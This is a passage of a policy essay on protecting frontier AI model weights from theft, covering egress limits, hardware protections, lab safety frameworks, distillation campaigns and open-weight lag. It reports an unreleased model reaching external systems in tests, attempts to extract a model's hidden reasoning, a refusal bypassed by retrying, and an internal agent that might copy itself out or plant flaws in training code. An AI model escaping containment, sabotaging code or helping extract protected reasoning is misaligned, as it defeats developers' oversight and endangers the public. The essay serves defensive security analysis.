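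The 0.5% ceiling is a good result for the set-up tested, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for a frontier developer. The prompts came from ordinary users, whereas a thief would look for prompts that leave the model more choices, and it isn't known how much that would help. The models were also far smaller than frontier ones. The tests left out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, a common way to speed up a service. Some versions of it allow more than one acceptable token, which would give the thief more choices to exploit.

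The method also depends on keeping the thief out of several parts of the system. A thief who controls the log can record the answer the model should have given and send something else. A thief who can predict the sample can hide data in messages that won't be checked, and one who can choose the seeds can encode data in that choice. The company therefore has to protect the gateway and the verification server better than the servers it is checking. It helps that the verification server doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out little more than a verdict.

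The check detects a leak only after it has happened, unless the company holds answers back until they pass. It also finds bugs that make a model give wrong answers, which may persuade companies to run it even if they think theft is unlikely. One of the five authors works at Anthropic, which already uses egress limits.

### What hardware adds

Caps and checks are meant to stop the weights from leaving the server, but the weights remain readable there. Special hardware can make them harder to read.

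The most developed option is confidential computing, which uses the protected area inside the chip that RAND wanted at SL4. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded. The system that holds the decryption key can check this statement before releasing the key. If an intruder has changed the code, the statement won't match the expected code and the weights stay encrypted.

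All this assumes that the chip maker has designed the protection properly, that the approved code doesn't leak the weights, and that every machine handling the weights has the protection. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out that one unprotected machine is enough to defeat the protection, and that Nvidia's largest protected system covers a single rack of chips. They add that current AI chips control access to the weights in their main memory but don't encrypt them there, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who can attach probes to the chip might therefore still read them. Jain and colleagues also cite measurements that put the delay added by the protection at about 10–20%.

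Confidential computing is commercially available, but companies have not finished making it work for large AI services. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Chips from different makers have no common attestation format, and engineers lack good ways to monitor a system designed to keep them from seeing inside it. Most of the work covers deployed models, although training systems hold equally valuable files.

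Gekker and colleagues ranked what the field should do, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth for importance. Four authors work for firms that sell AI security services, so they have an interest in more spending on security generally.

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a cheaper, software-only measure for rented hardware. They assume that the company's own server software is sound and that the thief is reading the chip's memory or data connections from outside, for example from a neighbouring machine in the same data centre. Server software normally stores a model's layers in order, in large unbroken blocks, so a thief can fairly easily reassemble the model from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM scatters the pieces and can reshuffle them from time to time. It also slows copying by filling the spare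 capacity of the connection between the chip and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM's extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would slow a thief but hardly stop one. They only emulated a second attack, on data passing through the connection, because a real one needs special equipment. The accuracy of stolen copies of a simple yes-or-no classifier fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

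The method adds little delay. Loading a model took 9 to 36 seconds longer, depending on its size, and each reshuffle took about a second and a half per chip. Answers were not measurably slower when reshuffles were infrequent.

CloakLM's protection is modest. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the weights remain in memory, but in the wrong order. The memory-dump test used one method of restoring the order, so a thief with a better method may do much more damage. CloakLM is a research prototype and seems most useful as an extra layer for companies that can't yet use confidential computing throughout.

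Secure weight modules exist only as a proposal, so a developer can't count on them for models it is training now. They correspond to the sealed devices that RAND wanted at SL5, and experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked them eighth for importance. The developer would have to trust the module's designer and everyone who helps make it. The module would also have to be powerful enough to run the model inside, since weights that leave it are exposed again. Nobody can give a reliable price before there is a design, but purpose-built chips are expensive and a frontier model needs many of them.

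### Where the limit fails

An egress limit applies only to the network. As Karvonen points out, someone could also carry the weights out of the building, so the limit protects the whole model only if physical security is perfect. In the formula, carrying out a disk corresponds to a very large B.

Some employees are also allowed to move the weights. A company has to copy a new model from where it was trained to where it will be served, and a cap low enough to stop a thief would make this take months. The cap therefore needs an exception for authorised transfers, and anyone who can use the exception can bypass the cap. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a malicious developer who uses valid credentials to send a complete copy to outside storage. They recommend giving developers as little access as possible, with credentials that expire quickly, and signing and logging transfers. RAND's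 rule that several people must approve each copy addresses the same problem. None of these measures helps much if the people who approve a transfer are conspiring to steal the weights.

Backups create a similar weakness. A company that encrypts its backups may guard them less carefully than the originals, but a thief who steals an encrypted backup needs only the key to read it. Keys are so small that no practical cap on data transfer would delay the theft of one. The key has to stay in separate, well-protected hardware, and the company should watch for unusual requests to restore a backup.

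A thief can copy a small model quickly even under a tight cap. At the same 2 megabytes a second, with only 0.5% of it usable, copying a model with 8 billion weights (about 16 gigabytes) would take 18.5 days, or less than two days if the thief compressed it by a factor of 10. Small models are cheap to run and may serve more customers, so a company might give them a higher cap than its best model, which would make theft even faster. Small models are mostly less dangerous today, but a company that gives one a dangerous ability can't rely on its size for protection. A cap also doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

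Brown and colleagues tested a way to trace copies that are stolen anyway. The company hides a label in the weights of each copy. The label records when and where the company installed that copy, so investigators who find a stolen model can tell which server it came from. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the label survived a short period of further training. The researchers did not test whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

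## What developers commit to on security, and what is known of their practice

Companies mostly choose which of these defences to use, and their safety frameworks are the main public evidence of what they have chosen. A security commitment is easiest to judge when the company states which capability triggers stronger protection, which attackers the protection should stop, and whether it is promising the protection or only recommending it. Anthropic stated all three fairly clearly in its 2025 policy and has since changed some of them.

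### Anthropic's standard in 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a capability threshold needed a stricter set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable.

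As METR quotes it, the main trigger for the third level, ASL-3, was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. The previous level had covered only opportunistic theft. Anthropic said the new one included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers would run only approved software. The company also introduced preliminary limits on outbound data. It hoped these would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't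 yet.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a longer list of planned controls from October 2024, which the company describes as non-binding. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights, and any access to the weights would be temporary. Security staff would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweep the offices for listening devices. Several of these controls resemble RAND's measures for SL3.

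Unlike RAND's SL3, Anthropic's ASL-3 mostly does not cover threats from insiders. Anthropic's policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones in the same month it activated ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk because there were few of them. This is a reasonable account of where most of the danger lies, but a single insider who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model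 without safeguards. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it. To its credit, the company published the change and listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among its next tasks.

### The other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires "appropriate" security controls at the "High" threshold, but that word does not specify which attackers the controls should stop. The threshold seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI has said that it deployed additional security controls in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

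OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains more detail. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI encrypts its model weights, requires several people to approve access, and logs that access. It also limits how fast authorised staff can query the model's parameters, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

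OpenAI doesn't name an attacker in this document either. It sorts dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons into three tiers, but it doesn't link the tiers to different levels of security. The measures it lists are spread across RAND's lowest three levels, and outsiders can't tell which level they meet without knowing how thoroughly OpenAI applies them.

The company's outside checks include certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and regular audits of its controls. These are evidence of an orderly security programme. But many ordinary businesses hold the same certificates, which were never meant to show that a company could keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

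OpenAI's commitments may also change soon. In August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

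Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. METR examined version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework and lists three groups of levels, covering misuse, automated AI research, and models that pursue goals nobody intended. A model reaches the first level for weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind recommends, but does not promise, different levels of security for different dangers.

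In the version of its policy that METR examined, Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta firmly commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the danger. But the word "uniquely" makes the threshold easier to avoid. However much a model helps a terrorist, it might not reach the threshold if a competitor's product helps just as much.

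xAI sets numerical thresholds and relies more on benchmark scores than most companies do. Numbers are easier for outsiders to check than words such as "severe". However, xAI describes them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

None of the twelve policies in METR's survey comes from a Chinese developer. By then, twenty companies had signed the international commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish such a policy. The lack of Chinese policies matters more for any Chinese model whose weights stay private than for models from developers such as DeepSeek, which nobody needs to steal because anyone can download their weights.

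Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

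The scores cover all of risk management, including security, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Their more useful finding for security is that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, and several measure risk relative to competitors. If every company measures risk this way, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

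### Why secure the weights if nobody else does?

Companies have a serious argument for making their security commitments depend on each other. Strong security slows research because engineers lose convenient tools and wait for approvals. If only one company adopts it, only that company's research slows, but a thief may still be able to steal a similar model from a competitor and do the same harm with it. This is a collective-action problem, because everyone would be safer if all the companies acted, but each has a reason to let the others go first.

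As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies have equally capable models, and thieves have a 10% chance of stealing each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model is stolen that year is then about 41%. If one company cuts its risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to about 36%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. The benefit of acting alone is probably even smaller, because thieves who find one company too difficult can move on to the next.

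Google DeepMind applies this reasoning in its framework, which recommends the highest levels of security only if the whole field adopts them. It also makes sense to vary the level of security with the danger a model poses. A model that helps amateurs with known weapons is a worry if almost anyone steals it. A model that could automate AI research would mainly be worth stealing for someone with the computers and staff to use it, such as a rival company or a state, and these more capable thieves are expensive to stop.

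The argument is weaker for a company that is well ahead. If its model can do something no other model can, thieves cannot steal an equivalent from another company, so the company's own security determines most of the risk. A security commitment that applies only once the whole field has acted would therefore protect the public least when one company's model was uniquely dangerous.

Another reply is that much of security is inexpensive or protects the developer's own property. A leading model is expensive to develop, so a company has good commercial reasons to keep it from competitors, whether or not anyone would use it to build a weapon. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights costs little. Anthropic's experience supports this reply. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost. Setting up its egress limits also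 helped the company by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

A company's interest in protecting its own investment gives it good reason to pay for security up to about SL3. Beyond that level, costs rise steeply, and the company has no commercial reason to count the harm that a stolen model does to others. If it spends only enough to protect its investment, its security will therefore be much weaker than the public would want.

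### What version 3 changed

Anthropic accepted much of the collective-action argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old version as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required measures in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the industry.

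Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that a developer might find it impossible to reach higher levels of security alone, as RAND had suggested about SL5. The second was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

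The first reason is stronger, since a promise that nobody can keep is worth little. The second applies mainly to pausing, and a company can improve its security without stopping altogether. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its competitors could also use this argument to justify almost any delay in protecting its models. Anthropic did reject the easier option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could meet them with little effort.

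The security parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, come down to the following.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Advice for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace rare experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at SL4 |
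| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research into extreme security; close monitoring of all important internal development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

In the first row Anthropic's own plan is at least as demanding as its advice, since ASL-3 is also meant to stop sophisticated criminals. In the other two rows the advice is more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 by itself.

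Some of the advice becomes binding under certain conditions. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model at the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at this level are already containing the risk, it will match them or wait until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort, but not necessarily to delay, when a competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost.

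The first condition covers a company that is well ahead, but Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. Both conditions that could lead to a delay apply only to the third row of the table. For a model that could replace rare weapons experts, SL4 is only a recommendation, even if Anthropic is far ahead.

The recommended level also depends on politics. Anthropic wants security that can stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to credible industry-wide safety rules. Companies and states that accept such rules would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. An effective agreement could therefore reduce security costs for everyone who joined, but this would be safe only if members could verify each other's compliance.

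### How much outsiders know

The policy commits Anthropic to maintaining certain protections but doesn't guarantee that they will work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The goals are not binding, but the company reports its progress on them, which gives outsiders an unusually detailed account of its security work.

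The largest security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Employees and the board see the full roadmap, but Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. The public will therefore have to take the company's word for whether it has met the goal. The date is also rather late, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and the defences it most wants for such models might not be ready by then.

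Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a more experimental goal of building a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from that month to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

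By October Anthropic had built prototypes and run real kinds of work in them to see how much productivity would suffer. It had done little on the physical security they would require, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is useful evidence on whether SL5 is possible, because it shows that a leading developer is taking network isolation seriously. But Anthropic is still a long way from the guarded buildings and vetted staff that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

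Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues proposed a similar check for catching stolen data, but Anthropic says its purpose is to detect a model that an intruder has secretly altered. As part of this work, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and it has so far found one very rare, harmless fault through the signatures.

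All of this information comes from Anthropic itself. The company commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the procedures in its policy, but the review does not cover whether its defences would prevent theft. OpenAI's governance framework mentions outside audits and testers hired to attack its systems, but reports none of their findings. Outsiders can only guess at the other developers' practice from their published policies.

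### Access, leaked code and stolen weights

Two incidents in the spring of 2026 showed how security can fail without a theft of weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that people had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through a vendor's environment. That spring Anthropic also accidentally exposed some of its own files and code. Both failures were much less serious than losing the weights of a frontier model would be.

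Someone with unauthorised access to a model can send it questions and use the answers. The weights stay where they are, so the company can cut off access when it discovers the problem. Until then, any filters and logs on that route continue to work, but the intruder can still do harm or save enough answers to train another model. If a company has restricted a model because it is dangerous, even temporary use by unauthorised people defeats the purpose of the restriction.

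A company can't take back leaked code. The code doesn't contain what the model learned in training, so nobody can run the model with the code alone. It may still help a competitor understand how a product works, or help an attacker find a weakness and plan a later theft.

Stolen weights are worse than either, because the thief has a working model and the company cannot cut off access or get the copy back.

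The incidents are only indirect evidence about the safety of Anthropic's weights, which have protections that ordinary files and customer logins don't. But they support RAND's warning about blind spots, because a company with more than 100 controls on its weights can still have mundane problems involving a vendor's account or a wrongly published file.

### What the lack of known thefts can tell us

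Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the two Anthropic incidents don't change that. How reassuring this finding is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that thieves have already stolen a frontier model's weights. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of any report should reduce that estimate to about 4%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented too, but the chance of a theft becoming public is probably low for the thieves who matter most.

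Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the victim would not notice anything missing. A state that stole a model could run it secretly in its own data centres, and would lose part of its advantage if the victim found out. A company that discovered a theft might keep quiet to avoid admitting it to customers and investors, or because its government asked it to.

The record is better evidence about some thieves than others. A criminal selling a stolen model would have to advertise it, and an activist would probably post it online. People would soon have noticed either, as they noticed the leaked Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted. So it is fairly likely that nobody has stolen and openly distributed the weights of a leading closed model. The record is much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has a copy.

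It is also a poor guide to the future, because models are becoming more valuable to steal. Anthropic expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target it, and no developer has publicly shown that it could stop them.

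## Risks that remain when the weights are secure

Even if nobody steals a developer's weights, its technology can still contribute to a catastrophe. Rivals can learn how it builds its models, train their own models on its models' answers, or wait until someone publishes an equally good model. Customers and staff can use the developer's own models to do harm. These possibilities all make weight security less valuable, but by very different amounts.

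### Know-how

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building a model, including network design, training data selection, and techniques for improving a model after its main training or running it more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's security scale to cover these insights, cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result.

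Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which newer ones soon overtake. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. However, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from a stolen method.

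Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread more widely. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in its code, documents, chat messages and slides, and in its researchers' heads. The most valuable methods may also fit in a few sentences, which is too little data for an egress limit to stop. Experts told the RAND team that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

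The report lists 44 ways to steal know-how. Most come from the earlier list for weights, and six are new:

- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the workplace
- surveillance from inside it
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
- getting them from former employees
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The 20 experts in the study worried most about routes that involve people. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. A company's own AI tools can also leak information, because a coding assistant that can read all the code may show an employee something meant for another team.

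The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each assumes that the company already has suitable protection for its weights.

| Level | Main measures added for know-how |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on key computers; private copies of AI tools for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted communication; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
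| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; isolated networks; soundproof and shielded rooms; rules on travel, publications and reporting relationships |
| ISL5 | Nobody working in more than one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site |

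The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person knows only part of it. This hinders AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that the top levels would be needed to defend against states and would be very disruptive, but they disagreed about whether any company's secrets were worth the disruption.

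Leaks of know-how weaken the case for weight security mainly where the thief is a state or a large company, since only they can afford to train a frontier model. A criminal gang or terrorist group could do far more with a finished model than with a training method, so these leaks barely weaken the case for SL3. They do more to weaken the case for SL4 and SL5, the most expensive levels, because a state that can't copy the weights may be able to hire or trick someone who knows how to make them. The state would still have to train its own model, which takes time.

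### Distillation

In distillation, which doesn't require a break-in, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write out its own reasoning. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

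In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, and said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. They bought access through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

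Later figures were much larger. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, another Chinese company. The reported peak was nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the answers for training. Such traffic is presumably harder to spot than bulk queries because the questions come from real people.

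OpenAI described a more technical campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI's models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable training material. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in a different conversation to reveal it. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users in July 2026, but did not say how many had succeeded.

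Outsiders can't easily check these accusations. Anthropic did describe its evidence, which included internet addresses and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its attackers to Moonshot, which had earlier denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Three American security agencies made similar accusations in September, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reported that China called them unfounded. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in stopping cheap competitors. Large-scale distillation is probably happening, but the totals and the identities of those responsible are mostly the companies' own claims.

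The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how good the resulting copies are. Tests of Kimi K3 are a rough guide. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A White House memo from April, quoted by ASIS International, warned of copies that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which suggests that they do worse on others. These comparisons are evidence that distillation has not brought the accused companies level with the frontier, but they can't isolate its effect, because the companies also do their own research and training.

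*Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and it fell behind with less. Hiding the reasoning therefore helps, but a student can apparently learn a good deal without it.

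OpenAI has since made the reasoning much harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against its successor. This doesn't protect ordinary answers, which customers have to be able to read. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's legitimate conversations.

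Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is a serious problem for a company that wants to keep its public models' abilities to itself. It is also a safety problem, because the new model doesn't inherit the original's filters, and OpenAI suspects that skills learned from harmless coding answers may carry over to hacking. But distillation requires being able to query the original. If a company keeps its most dangerous model internal, outsiders mostly can't distill it, though they could still get its abilities by stealing the weights. Stealing the weights also gives them an exact copy, while distillation produces an imperfect one and may be cut off partway through if they lose access.

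### Open-weight models

Criminals who can get what they want from an open-weight model have no reason to steal a closed one. The value of weight security therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better on an index of many tests. This is a lenient standard, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the comparisons Epoch made by resampling the test scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag was six months.

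Epoch thinks the true gap between open-weight and closed models may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

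In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put their lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

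The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the test doesn't show what either model could do against a well-protected company. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, they got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

Other estimates are similar or a little longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Signal and Syntax, a site that summarises AI research, reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields, whereas AISI found a gap of five months on short hacking tasks.

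If an equally capable open-weight model appears L months after a closed one, preventing theft of the closed model keeps the capability from thieves for at most L months, because after that they can download an equivalent. If stealing it would have taken them two months, security delays them by only L − 2 months. Published lags are measured between release dates, so any time the closed model spends in internal use before release must be added. With a four-month lag and three months of internal use, a thief who stole the model at the start of that use would have the capability seven months before the open-weight release.

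Armed guards and isolated networks may be worth paying for even if they gain only this much time, because defenders can use it. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers have anything similar. How much this helps depends on how long the preparation takes. The table assumes that the lag is four months, that thieves would otherwise steal the model on the first day, and that defenders start work that day and are safe once they finish.

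| Time defenders need | Months exposed if thieves steal the model | Months exposed if security stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 |
| 24 months | 24 | 20 |

Weight security prevents all the exposure if companies can fix the vulnerable software in three months, but only a sixth of it if they have to replace old equipment in power stations, which could easily take two years. The argument for buying time therefore holds for dangers that people can fix quickly, provided they do the work.

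The lag may also differ between dangers. AISI says its results cover only hacking and support no conclusions about other abilities. Even for hacking, it does not claim that open-weight models will catch up with recent closed models at the same speed. In April 2026, two of those closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. For biological weapons the lag could be much longer, particularly if developers withhold the weights of models that could help make them. In that case L might be years, and preventing theft would be worth far more than the average lag for general ability suggests.

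The lag also depends partly on security. When Epoch and AISI measured it, nobody was known to have stolen and published the weights of a leading closed model. One such leak would cut the lag for that model to zero for everybody. A company that dropped its security because the lag was only four months could shorten the lag further.

Getting a model a few months early may also matter more to some thieves than to others. A criminal who wants to hack companies loses little by waiting four months for a free model. A state competing to automate AI research might use a stolen model to build the next one sooner, and keep that advantage after the stolen model was out of date. Open-weight models therefore greatly weaken the case for spending heavily to secure a typical commercial model, which is only slightly better than its predecessors. They weaken the case much less for a model with a dangerous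 new ability that open-weight developers can't or won't reproduce.

### Misuse by customers and staff

Securing a model's weights does not stop people who have permission to use the model from misusing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people misused Claude without stealing its weights, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The company disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, one hacking group, whose methods resembled those of a known Russia-based group, allegedly took over WhatsApp accounts and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi.

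Defenders of weight security answer that Anthropic could detect and stop the misuse only because Claude was running under its control. This is a good answer, and it means that safeguards and security depend on each other. Attackers who get an unfiltered copy can avoid the filters, and they don't need to steal the weights if the public product gives them the same help. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, so its cases don't show how much it missed.

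An employee who is allowed to run the model without its usual filters can misuse it without copying the weights. Some of the controls that protect weights, such as access logs, staff screening and two-person approval, would also help here if the company applied them to running the model as well as to copying it. These controls work less well against senior managers, who can change the rules or choose the people who approve exceptions.

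### Harm from internal deployment

An AI agent working inside the company could also do harm without anyone stealing anything. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, which guard against theft, also work reasonably well against an agent that tries to copy itself to outside computers. They do much less to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, for example by hiding a flaw in the training code it was asked to write. To prevent that, the company needs narrow permissions and people or programs that check the agent's work.

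The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important task in AI security, and rules for what AI agents may do as the third, so they seem to have taken both problems seriously. If internal agents turn out to cause most of the risk, a company that spends nearly all its security budget on stopping thieves will have spent it badly, though it would still need to guard the weights.

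### Power in the hands of those who hold the model

Critics of strong secrecy worry that it could concentrate power. If one company or government has a model that can do the work of thousands of researchers or hackers, and nobody else can get one, even by stealing it, its leaders have a large advantage. They could use the model to spy on opponents or influence an election.

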